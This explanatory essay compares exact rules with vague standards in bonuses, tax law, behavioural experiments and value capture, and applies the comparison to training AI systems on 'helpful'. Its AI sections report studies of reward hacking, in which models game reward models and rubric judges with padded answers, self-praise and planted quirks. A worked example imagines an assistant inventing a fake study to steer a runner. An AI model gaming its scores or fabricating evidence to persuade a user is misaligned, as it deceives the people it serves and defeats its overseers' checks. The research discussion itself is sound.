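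After paying her, the school keeps 0.046 under the secret scheme and 0.041 under the best published menu. But if she is only a quarter as risk-averse, and luck in the tests is as bad for her as before, no version of the coin toss does as well as the best published menu.

More generally, Ederer and colleagues find that hidden weights do better when the teacher has only a weak private preference between the subjects, when she is very risk-averse, when the school badly needs both subjects taught, and when luck has little effect on the test results or affects both subjects alike. They always do worse if the head knows which subject the teacher finds easier or doesn't care enough about balance, or if the teacher is too tolerant of risk to insure herself.

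If the school can publish any formula, however complicated, then for every coin-toss scheme there is a formula that gives the teacher the same reasons to work and costs the school less. Ederer and colleagues set such formulas aside because they are hard to describe and people respond to them poorly. This is a sensible reason, but it makes the coin toss a substitute for a more complicated exact rule, so the result does not show that exactness is the problem.

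The secret scheme is also precise. The teacher knows both formulas and the odds, and once the coin has landed her bonus is a matter of arithmetic. A precise rule can be secret, just as a vague standard can be public. Ederer and colleagues cite legal scholars who think that vague standards reduce gaming. The mechanism in their model could carry over to such standards, since a person who can't tell how a court will read "reasonable" also faces a risk and may respond by staying well clear of the line. In another version of the model, the head chooses between the two formulas after seeing the results, which balances the teacher's efforts even better. This is closer to a vague standard because he settles part of the rule's content afterwards. Unlike a coin toss, though, a vague standard leaves the teacher room to argue that her year's work was "reasonable".

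### A general rule against tax avoidance

Tax is the obvious place to look for gaming, because the rules are exact and skilled advisers are paid to study them. The tax lawyer David Weisbach, whom Ederer and colleagues cite, complicates Kaplow's advice to save rules for common cases. He argues that if the law taxes a rare transaction too lightly because nobody thought it worth a rule, advisers will notice and the transaction will become more common. Legislators can keep adding rules, or they can add one broad standard that also covers transactions advisers haven't devised yet.

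Britain took the second course in the Finance Act 2013. The Act's general anti-abuse rule, which is a standard in the sense used here despite its name, lets the tax authority cancel the benefit of "abusive" arrangements. Arrangements are abusive if nobody could reasonably regard them as a reasonable course of action, given the tax provisions involved and all the circumstances. The Act lists some signs that arrangements may be abusive, including contrived or abnormal steps and an intention to exploit shortcomings in the provisions. The authority must ask an independent panel for its opinion before using the power. In its first opinion, in 2017, the panel found that a scheme that rewarded employees through gold bullion was not a reasonable course of action.

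The test is deliberately lenient. A taxpayer is safe if reasonable people could disagree about the arrangement. Canada's Supreme Court similarly held in 2005 that the taxpayer gets the benefit of the doubt when abuse is unclear under that country's general anti-avoidance rule. This leniency protects people who plan honestly, but it also removes much of the risk meant to deter others. Until 2016, a taxpayer who lost under the British rule usually paid only the tax he had tried to avoid. Parliament then added a penalty of 60% of the tax at stake, which gave cautious taxpayers more to guard against.

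It is hard to say how well the British rule works. The tax authority's estimates of revenue lost to avoidance have fallen a good deal since the mid-2000s, but the decline began before the rule existed. Parliament had also made promoters disclose their schemes from 2004, and from 2014 it let the authority collect disputed tax before a case was over. Any of these measures could explain the fall. If the rule works mainly by deterrence, there is no record of the schemes it prevented.

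The anti-abuse rule supplements the exact rules and matters only to someone who has arranged his affairs oddly. An ordinary taxpayer can still look up his rate and allowances. A tax code whose only rule was to pay a reasonable amount would invite a different kind of abuse.

### Loophole-seekers and people who think well of themselves

English and American law has long included equity, a body of doctrine that lets judges depart from strict rules on moral grounds. *Behavioral Equity* (Feldman and Smith, 2013) traces the idea to Aristotle, who compared it to the flexible lead rulers that builders on Lesbos bent to the shape of a stone. In a 1920 American case, an actress escaped a film contract because she had been under age when she signed it. The court then refused, on equitable grounds, to stop the studio from interfering with her new contract. On the usual economic account, equity's vague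 moral language mainly hurts people who look for loopholes, as she did, because they can't plan around a judge's sense of fairness.

Feldman and Smith object that this account leaves out most wrongdoing. Many psychological studies suggest that much of it comes from people who consider themselves decent and interpret their duties to allow what they already wanted to do. Vague norms make this easy. In one line of experiments, people became less generous when they could point to some moral ambiguity in the situation. Vagueness may therefore help people who deceive themselves, even though it frustrates those who cheat deliberately.

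They also separate three levels of behaviour that discussions of "compliance" don't distinguish. A builder may evade a contract, do exactly what it requires, or do the job well, which they call performance. They claim that specific terms move well-meaning people from evasion up to compliance but can discourage them from doing any better. Their main experimental evidence for the second part is a study by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, in which an employer could either set a minimum output or let the worker choose how much to produce. Workers produced less when there was a minimum, and said afterwards that they took it as a sign of distrust. But the workers without a minimum had no instruction about quantity at all, not even a vague one, so the result is better evidence about distrust than about exactness.

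Feldman and Smith conclude that lawmakers should weigh the losses from more evasion against the gains from better performance. They think evasion matters more in much of tax law, so narrower rules are usually better there. This need not contradict Weisbach's argument, because he was worried about expert planners and they are worried about ordinary taxpayers who round things in their own favour. The two groups respond to different wording, but one tax code has to cover both.

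### Experiments on following rules

Feldman and Smith later tested some of these ideas with Constantine Boussalis, in *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance* (2018). They asked people to edit a document and independently varied whether the instructions were detailed or general, whether they mentioned good faith, and whether participants expected someone to review their work. Because people could do more editing than the instructions required, the experimenters could measure compliance and performance separately. People with detailed instructions performed better than those with the vague standard, although the experimenters had expected detailed instructions combined with review to improve compliance and harm performance.

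The likely reason is that people need to be told what good editing involves. "Improve this document" is little help to someone who doesn't know what is wrong with it. The result counts against the idea that exact wording generally discourages people from doing more than the minimum. It is weaker evidence about norms like "don't be cruel", which most adults understand well enough without a list.

*Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms* (Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema, 2023) reports a more direct study of temptation, with 3,226 Americans recruited online. In the main experiment, 1,620 people in eight groups of about 200 moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then over a finish line. They started with 20 points, worth £1, and lost a point every second until they finished. The instructions said that the rule was to wait for the green light, which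 came after 12 seconds. There was no punishment for going early.

When the light went straight from red to green, 58% of participants waited for green. For other participants the light turned yellow after nine seconds, and only 39% of them waited for green. The share who jumped the red light did not change, and the whole difference came from people who moved between the ninth and twelfth seconds, gaining at most three points, or 15 pence. So roughly one person in five would follow the rule at a red light but not at a yellow one.

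Other groups first saw what an earlier participant had done. When the light had no yellow phase, 47% waited after seeing someone go immediately, 39% after seeing someone go at nine seconds, and 64% after seeing someone wait. Bad examples reduced waiting more than good examples increased it. The yellow light and the example of someone going at nine seconds together reduced waiting no more than either did alone, as one would expect if some people need only one excuse.

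Molleman and colleagues then asked 1,606 other people to rate how socially appropriate each action was, from 1 to 4, and paid them for matching another person's rating. Going at nine seconds scored 1.81 when the light was still red and 2.49 when it was yellow. Expected obedience fell from 55% to 48%. So the participants who went on yellow were probably right to think others would mind less.

The experiment tested an exact rule, so it does not prove that vague rules fail. "Wait until the light turns green" plainly forbids going on yellow. The situation was unclear because American lights do not turn yellow between red and green, and Molleman and colleagues say that rules with ambiguous wording need separate study. In one way, their finding is more worrying for defenders of precision, because people invented a doubt even though the rule was exact. Participants also had no loophole to exploit,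 since they could not obey the words of the rule and still save time. The experiment therefore can't show whether loopholes undermine exact rules more than excuses undermine vague ones.

*Social Norms, Self-Interest and Ambiguity of Legal Norms* (Feldman and Harel, 2008) reports earlier experiments comparing legal rules with standards. The two had similar effects on compliance when people knew nothing about what others did. Once people had that information, it mattered whether the law was a rule or a standard, and news that others were disobeying had a much greater effect than news that they were obeying. A second study found a similar relationship between legal ambiguity and self-interest. These findings fit the traffic-light results on bad examples, and suggest that imprecise wording does little harm unless people have a reason to want a lenient reading.

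These findings conflict less than they seem to, because people exploit exact and vague terms in different ways. To exploit an exact term, a person has to find a loophole, which is a gap between the words and their purpose. This takes skill or a paid adviser, but the loophole will stand up even in front of a hostile judge. A vague term lets people make excuses, which takes no skill. An excuse works as long as the person making it also decides whether it is good enough, and it may fail when someone else decides. Under the British anti-abuse rule, officials, a panel and the courts decide, whereas the participants at the traffic light answered to nobody.

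So a vague norm resists abuse best when someone independent will apply it later and can penalize violations. If *U.S. News* dropped its formula and asked each law school to report whether it was serving its graduates well, every school would say yes. When nobody will check, an exact rule makes it harder for people to avoid admitting to themselves that they broke it, though the yellow light example shows that some still will.

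### Value capture

People who use a loophole or an excuse usually still have some idea of what the norm was for, but *Value Capture*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024), describes people who lose track of that purpose. His example is a couple, John and Shelley, who went on a long European holiday with a relative of his. They wouldn't go to the opera with her because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily Fitbit goals. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, and that the step count was just clearer to them than any reason to go.

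Value capture, as he defines it, begins with a person or group whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. They are in a setting, often an institution, that offers an explicit and usually simplified version of those values. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning, whether or not they adopt it willingly.

Nguyen discusses the law school rankings again, using a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. The schools that chased the formula may have kept their own values and responded to pressure, since a fall in the rankings meant fewer donations and applicants. The applicants are his example of capture. Before the rankings, many had to ask whether they wanted a school devoted to research, corporate practice or social activism. Afterwards, most seemed to want the "best" school, as the list defined it. Governments reacted similarly to the United Nations'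 Human Development Index. Its makers published it with long warnings that it grossly oversimplified the quality of life, and no reward depended on it, yet governments became intensely concerned about their rank.

The variety that matters most for moral words is what Nguyen calls application capture, in which people keep the same word for what they value but come to apply it by a metric. An academic may still say that she cares about truth and understanding, but judge each of her papers by how often others cite it. Similarly, if a hospital counts injuries by extra days in bed, its staff could gradually stop noticing humiliation, even though they sincerely say they want to avoid harm and none of them is gaming the definition.

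Nobody is obviously immune to value capture. Nguyen said in an interview that one might expect philosophers of all people to resist it, but that they are "vulnerable as hell" (Daily Nous, 2026).

*Is “Value Capture” a Convincing Objection to Gamification?*, a reply to an earlier draft of Nguyen's paper, argues that he looks for reflection at the wrong time. Someone who buys a Fitbit has already thought about her health and decided not to rethink it every day, as another person might decide to eat the same breakfast every morning. The reply argues that this is acceptable if she adopted the measure willingly and checks from time to time that her reasons still hold.

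Nguyen largely agrees in his published paper, where he does not count such a person as captured. He describes using a Fitbit for a few months and then asking whether he feels better and his body works better, and he calls this the controlled use of a proxy. The remaining dispute is about the person who chose freely and never reconsidered. She fails the reply's condition of periodic checking, so something has gone wrong on either view. But then the fault lies in her failure to check, and an exact measure only makes that failure more tempting.

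Without measures, though, people often can't tell whether their work is achieving anything, as the political scientist Yascha Mounk points out in a conversation with Nguyen that *Metrics* summarises. The traffic-light experiment also suggests that vague goals can make it easier for people to excuse themselves. Someone whose only aim is to "get fit" can persuade herself that a lazy week was a rest her body needed, and a step counter makes that harder to believe.

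## Turning a value word into a score for an AI system

Developers can't train a language model to be helpful without some kind of score. In reinforcement learning, the usual method, the model writes many answers, each answer gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to write more answers like the high-scoring ones. Somebody has to decide how to turn the word "helpful" into a score, and that decision largely determines what the model learns.

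### From people's choices to a reward model

Most people would struggle to say whether an answer deserves 7.3 out of 10, but they can usually say which of two answers is better. Developers therefore collect comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the AI company Anthropic showed crowdworkers pairs of answers and largely let them use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of the data. The company did partly define "helpful" by telling the workers that "lying isn't helpful".

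*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) includes the instructions OpenAI gave its raters. Under these instructions, a helpful answer follows the user's intention and helps solve the task, but being truthful and harmless usually matters more. The priority reverses if one answer is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the stakes are not high. In borderline cases, raters had to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. The instructions are more a standard than a rule, because raters must judge what counts as "much" or "slightly".

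Training needs far more scores than people can supply, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's choices. It gives each answer *i* a number *R*ᵢ, which developers fit to the comparisons by assuming that

P(people prefer *i* to *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ)).

An answer that scores one point higher than its rival should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores three points higher should win 95%. Developers can use the scores for reinforcement learning, or have the model write *n* answers and keep the highest-scoring one (best-of-*n* selection).

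A developer who leaves "helpful" undefined still ends up with an exact score for every possible answer, based on a definition that nobody wrote or can read.

### The arithmetic of Goodhart's law

A reward model is a proxy, and proxies tend to fail when people rely on them too heavily. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the best-known wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

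The simplest version of the law needs only one assumption about errors. Suppose an answer's score *S* is its true value *V* plus an error *X*, where *V* and *X* are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean zero. The best prediction of *V* from *S* is then a straight line through zero, whose slope is the covariance of *V* and *S* divided by the variance of *S*. Since the error is independent of the value, that covariance is just Var(*V*), and so

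E[*V* | *S* = *s*] = *s* × Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*X*)).

If the value and the error have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real on average, so an answer that scores 4 points above average is only about 2 points better than average. If the error has three times the variance of the value, the answer is on average only 1 point better. This is harmless, because a higher score still means a better answer on average.

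The result is very different if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. In this example, the true value is still normal with variance 1, but the chance that the error exceeds *x* is 1/*x*² for any *x* above 1. The table gives the average true value of the answers that score above a threshold. The average for all answers is 0.

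| Keep only answers scoring above | Normal error, variance 1 | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.10 |

With the heavy tail, stricter selection makes the answers worse. A true value of 10 is almost impossible, but an error of 20 occurs once in 400 answers, so nearly every answer that scores above 20 does so because of error alone. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result. If the error is independent of the true value and its tail is heavy enough compared with the value's, the average true value of the selected answers falls back to the average for all answers as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected answers grows without limit.

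El-Mhamdi and Hoang show how much the tail of the error distribution matters, even when the score and the goal have a correlation of 0.99. With a heavy-tailed error, they estimate that selecting fewer than the top 14% of answers can be counterproductive. By their formula for normal errors, selection could be as strict as picking the best answer in about fifty billion before it became counterproductive.

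Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models and found that the scores looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. Heavy tails are therefore more a risk for future reward models than an explanation of past failures. They add that real errors are probably not independent of true value, and dependence can make the outcome worse than the formulas suggest. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a case where large errors coincide with low true values, so selecting for the score drives the true value towards its minimum of zero.

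### How far it pays to optimize

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Human ratings were too expensive for this, so a large reward model stood in for the human raters and supplied the "true" scores. The researchers used its verdicts on up to 90,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, optimized against those, and checked what happened to the true score. It rose at first and then fell, while the score they were optimizing went on rising. They called this overoptimization. For best-of-*n* selection, the true gain closely followed

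*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the ones the model used to give, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and has vanished by twice that distance. Larger reward models and more data delayed the fall. Gao and colleagues pointed out that normal, independent error can't explain these curves, because under the formula for such errors the true value never falls as the score rises.

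*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall even in methods that drop the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

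√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is how far training may move the model, equal to *d*² in the previous formula. Whichever of log *M* and *K* is smaller sets the limit. If a developer has collected few comparisons, further optimization achieves nothing and may do harm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, so it raises the limit by only about 41%. The formula fitted their experiments closely.

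In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that knows its environment well and maximizes a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, the result is catastrophic unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. One condition is that almost all possible outcomes are much worse than the present, so an agent that pursues a slightly wrong goal very competently will probably reach one of them. An incompetent agent would be safe because it could not reach them. The proof covers objectives learned from human feedback as well as ones that programmers write by hand, so designers can't avoid the problem by leaving the value word undefined. But Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe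 and produces valuable results.

### Rubrics as rewards

Since 2025, many researchers have replaced reward models with rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question and label each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. While the model trained, another language model, the judge, checked its answers against the list. In one version the score was a weighted sum,

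*r* = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ,

where *c*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if not. An essential criterion had a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. In the other version the judge read the whole list and gave a single mark from 1 to 10.

The weighted sum makes a word that covers several qualities exact by fixing how much of one makes up for a lack of another. With these weights, an answer can omit an essential point and more than make up for it by including two important points or four optional ones.

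A rubric score can't exceed 1, which rules out the enormous errors behind the table above. But training can still go wrong if the rubric gives some kinds of answer more credit than they deserve, because the model will learn to write more of them.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found two ways a model can raise its score without doing what the score was meant to reward, which is usually called reward hacking. They trained a model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong judge to score its answers, and checked the scores by having three of the best available models apply the same rubrics.

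With the weak judge, the score rose sharply but the panel's scores soon levelled off. At each stage the researchers measured what share of the judge's newly credited criteria all three panel members rejected. During training, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The weak judge often gave credit for half of a two-part requirement, or for something the answer only implied. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

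But training with a stronger judge did not fix the rubric's flaws. Frontier models that compared medical answers using the rubric rated the model trained with the strong judge better on 85.8% of questions. When they compared the answers without the rubric, they rated the untrained model better on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by about one point but lowered conciseness by nearly three, relevance by about one and factual correctness by almost one.

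Mahmoud and colleagues think the contents of the rubrics explain much of this. About 90% of the rubric weight went to including something, and less than 9% went to being correct or leaving something out. Listing facts that a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer could be bloated or misleading. Their evidence is correlational, since they did not rebalance the rubrics and train again.

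### Whether exact wording is to blame

These results don't show whether defining "helpful" more exactly causes the damage, though they seem to support people who distrust definitions. Testing that requires either comparing exact criteria with less exact ones or keeping the criteria fixed and changing something else, and researchers have now done both.

Gunjal and colleagues trained one model on a judge's overall rating of each answer, from 1 to 10 with no criteria, and another on rubrics written for each question. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded against criteria written by doctors, the first model scored 23.9% and the second 35.9%. In their main experiments, a fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", also did worse than rubrics written for each question. So more specific criteria gave better results than vaguer ones or none. This may overstate the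 benefit, because HealthBench also uses rubrics and the same judge model scored answers in both training and testing. But the rubric-trained models also did better on a multiple-choice science test, where answers are simply right or wrong.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the most direct test of the cause. The researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics with the usual weighted sum. Its coverage of the HealthBench criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score for appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A judge gave the appropriateness score using separate criteria that doctors had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. A user who wrote only "My baby has a fever" got an answer of nearly 11,000 characters that failed both of the doctors' criteria.

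The researchers then kept every criterion word for word and changed only how the score combined them:

| How the score uses the criteria | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups in which every criterion must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Much of the harm therefore came from how the score weighed the criteria against each other, not from how they were worded. The researchers could see the problem before any training by editing answers. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the summed score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Limiting answer length during training made answers 42% shorter but barely improved appropriateness.

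This result partly supports the defenders of many-sided words, because the model did worst when the score used fixed weights for the criteria. The overall mark leaves the weighing to the judge, much as "neglect" leaves it to a court. But the model trained on the overall mark also ended far below the untrained model, so leaving the weights open solved less than half of the problem. The pattern also varied by subject. In science, changing only how the criteria were combined helped little, while in creative and other writing, training on a weighted sum improved the answers.

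An exact target can also resist heavy optimization if it matches the goal. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compares two ways of picking the best of many candidate solutions. One runs each candidate to see whether it works, and the other uses a trained judge's scores. With the exact test, the true score rose steadily to 0.83 as the number of candidates grew. With the judge, it peaked at around 512 candidates and had fallen to 0.10 by 2,048, although the judge's scores kept rising. Nobody has an exact test like this for "helpful".

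If a value word is left undefined, whoever does the scoring has to interpret it. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same medical rubrics with five different judges. The resulting models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 before training. The gap between the highest and lowest of the five scores was about as large as the smallest gain from training. What "helpful" meant in training therefore depended partly on the judge, not only on the text of the rubrics. A judge's quirks can also affect the model's answers. After training with one of the judges, 97% of the answers in one test reached the 4,000-character limit, compared with 4% before training.

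Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted such quirks in a judge's scores. They treat a score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and in each run they added a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. With the bonus for self-praise, the model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after ordinary training and 42.8 before any training. In instruction following, it discovered the bonus for particular words after about 116 steps and the bonus for self-praise after 478. The words were slightly more common in good answers from the start, so ordinary training was already encouraging them.

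People who learn what an examiner likes can also exploit gaps between the score and the goal, but a model in training may have its answers scored hundreds of thousands of times and can find quirks that no person would notice. Overoptimization therefore results mainly from such a gap combined with enough optimization to find it. A written definition makes some gaps easier to see, since anyone can read a rubric and notice that it omits brevity. If the word is left undefined, the gaps are in the judge's interpretation and are harder to see, although there may be fewer of them if the judge is good.

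Undefined words seem useful as a check on training. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, judges who asked only which answer was better noticed bloat and errors that the rubric had left out. This worked because nobody had trained the model on those judgments. If developers did, they would be using the same kind of score that Gunjal and colleagues found worse than a rubric.

### Three readings of "helpful"

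If any single score for "helpful" will have gaps, developers might do better to keep several readings of the word and choose answers that do well on all of them. Suppose a runner with a sore knee asks an assistant for a training plan for a race in six weeks. "Helpful" could mean giving him what he asked for, getting him to the finish line, or leaving his knee healthy a year from now. Answer A is a demanding plan that ignores the knee. Answer B is a gentler plan that explains which kinds of pain mean he should stop. Answer C is a slightly easier version of A with a brief warning.

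| Answer | What he asked for | Finishing the race | His knee in a year | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 1 | 4.3 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

A developer who had settled on the first reading would get A, but B does better on both the average and the worst case. Keeping all three readings protects the runner here because A does well on only one of them.

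Answer D is a carefully paced plan that starts with ten days' rest. To make sure he takes the rest, the assistant invents a study in which every runner who skipped it tore a ligament. D gives him a detailed plan, gets him to the finish and protects his knee, so it scores 9 on all three readings. It beats B on both the average and the worst case. D loses only when the first reading is used alone, in which case A wins. Keeping several readings has not helped, because none of them includes honesty.

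If lying to someone is clearly unhelpful, these may never have been admissible sharpenings of "helpful", but the developer would have had to think of answers like D to notice.

Once she has noticed, she can add honesty as a fourth reading. If D scores 0 on it and B scores 8, D still has the higher average, 6.75 to 6.5, because its other marks make up for the lie, just as extra advice made up for a missing referral in the medical rubrics. Ranking answers by their lowest score would put B ahead, 6 to 0. But it would also rank a bland answer that scored 4 on everything above one that scored 10 on three readings and 3 on the fourth, and a single badly chosen reading could rule out every good answer.

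### What disagreement can reveal

Experiments with several judges or several sets of criteria support both parts of the example. Before rubrics became common, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that combining several reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the models made some of the same mistakes.

Liu and colleagues found that averaging two judges' marks did not beat using the better judge alone. The averaged marks produced a model that scored 0.307, while the judges individually produced models that scored 0.296 and 0.338. When the researchers ignored the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most, the score rose to 0.347. Disagreement was therefore a useful sign that neither judge's mark could be trusted.

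Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, kept the same judge but left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the model could not count on a trick that satisfied one criterion. This is close to keeping several readings of a value word and using a different one each time. Without this method, the training judge's score on hard medical questions rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then declined. On science questions, the method raised the stronger judge's score late in training by up to 7 points, but that score still fell by 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the method. Leaving out criteria at random also can't make up for criteria that were missing from the rubric to begin with.

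There is a mathematical reason for this limit. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider *J* judges whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ with one another. The error of their average has variance

σ²(1/*J* + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J*).

Averaging the scores of ten judges cuts the error variance to a tenth of a single judge's variance, σ², if their errors are uncorrelated. If the correlation between judges' errors is 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.55σ², and adding more judges can't bring it below half of σ².

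The judges' scores can't reveal this shared error either. If every judge gives an answer 9, its true quality could be 9, or it could be 2 with every judge overrating it by 7. The scores are identical in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can separate these cases without further assumptions or some outside measure of quality. All three readings overrate D for the same reason, so the developer has no warning.

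### When uncertainty is a safeguard

Averaging the scores from several readings of "helpful", or taking the lowest, still produces a single exact score. A system that maximizes this score has a fixed, though more complicated, objective, and the argument of Marklund and colleagues can still apply. "Helpful" stays open only if the system can later learn which reading is right.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has long argued that AI systems should remain uncertain about what people want, because this gives them a reason to ask and to accept correction. In the runner's case, suppose each of the three original readings is equally likely to be what he means, and that asking him lowers the score by one point. Without asking, the assistant's best choice among A, B and C is B, with an expected score of 6. If it asks first, it can give him A when he means the first reading and B when he means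 either of the others. This averages 7.3, or 6.3 after the deduction, so it should ask. An assistant that was certain of the first reading would give him A without asking.

But if D is available, the assistant should no longer ask, because it can expect 9 by giving him D immediately and only 8.3 by asking first. It is still uncertain which of the three readings is right, but that makes almost no difference to what it should do. It has no uncertainty about the question that matters, which is whether he minds being lied to.

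Uncertainty about "helpful" therefore protects people when at least one reading counts against the bad answer and the system either cannot offset that with high marks elsewhere or has a good reason to ask. Limiting the search also helps, since a search through thousands of answers is more likely to find one like D. Uncertainty does not protect people from an omission that all the readings share. To catch the lie in D, someone outside the scoring has to look for the study and find that it does not exist.

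## Moral progress and the reinterpretation of inherited words

A whole society can overlook something that a moral word covers. For centuries, many people who cared about justice did not think they owed it to slaves. Those who changed their minds concluded that "unjust" had applied to slavery all along, so they did not need a new word for what was wrong with it.

Some defenders of imprecise moral words build an argument on changes like this one:

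1. Much moral progress has come from people seeing that a moral word they already used covers more than they had thought.
2. They could see this only because the word meant more than the definition they would have given at the time.
3. If they had adopted an exact definition earlier, the word would have meant no more than that definition.
4. So exact definitions would have hindered much moral progress.

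This argument relies on people being able to find out that they have misunderstood a word like "just". Unlike the argument from adaptability that Lanius rejected, it does not rely on borderline cases. Slavery was not a borderline case for the many slaveholders who thought it was clearly just, and they were clearly wrong.

### Moody-Adams on deepened concepts

The best-known defence of the first premise is Michele Moody-Adams's *The Idea of Moral Progress* (1999). She argues that people make progress in moral belief by deepening their grasp of concepts they already have, such as justice or compassion. They see more of what the concept covers and find an account of it that fits their experience better. They make progress in practice when they change their behaviour and institutions to match. All such progress is local because it is judged by the standard of a particular concept, so a country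 can become more just while becoming less kind. This claim is more modest than the Enlightenment view that history tends towards freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, recent writers increasingly agree that progress is merely possible and, where it happens, local and uneven.

Moody-Adams argues that moral insights must draw on old concepts, because an insight spreads only if people can understand it, and they could not understand one expressed in wholly new concepts. On this view, if slaveholders already had the concept of justice, they can't be excused on the grounds that nobody had yet thought of the idea that condemned them. She concludes that past societies went wrong by refusing to examine what they were doing.

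Julia Hermann, in *Moral progress in beliefs and practices*, doubts that moral insight usually comes before changes in practice. She thinks people work out what justice means partly by drafting laws, changing them and trying out policies such as an unconditional basic income. Moody-Adams allows that practice sometimes changes before belief, but thinks this is less typical. In *The dynamics of moral progress*, Hermann goes further and says the main cause of progress is change in people's social and economic conditions and in what they are in a position to know. If she is right, words matter less than the argument implies. Her account also suggests a use for exact definitions that is missing from the argument. A law that defines "unfair dismissal" in detail is an experiment that helps people find out what fairness at work requires, and they can learn more from it if they know exactly what was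 tried.

### Concept and conception

Philosophers usually explain how a word can mean more than its users' definition by distinguishing a concept from a conception, as John Rawls did in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls thought that people with rival conceptions of justice still share the concept. They agree that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between people in assigning basic rights and duties, and that their rules strike a proper balance between competing claims. They disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper.

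In a 1972 essay for The New York Review of Books, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin turned this into a theory of how to read a constitution. He imagines telling his children not to treat others unfairly. He has some examples in mind, but he expects the children to deal with situations he never thought of, and he accepts that he may be wrong about one of his own examples. If a child convinces him that something he thought fair was unfair, he will say that his instruction covered it from the start. He gave them the concept of fairness. Had he told them to settle hard cases by Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, he would have given them a conception, and his own opinion would have been decisive.

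Dworkin denies that the first instruction is vague. It would be vague only if it were a failed attempt to state a particular conception of fairness. Adding detail would not make it more precise, because a list of approved and forbidden acts is a different kind of instruction. The children also can't do whatever they like, since they can be wrong about what is fair. "Unfair" could still have a sharp boundary that the family has yet to find. The second premise therefore requires only that a word's meaning can differ from what people currently think it means. Realists who hold that moral words keep their reference when usage changes already accept this.

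Dworkin's example makes reinterpretation look easier than it is in law, because the father is still there to hear the child's argument and accept or reject it. The people who wrote an old constitution are dead, so the judges who reinterpret their words need only convince one another.

### "Cruel and unusual" since 1791

One of Dworkin's examples was the Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". The phrase comes from the English Bill of Rights of 1689, and the states ratified the amendment in 1791.

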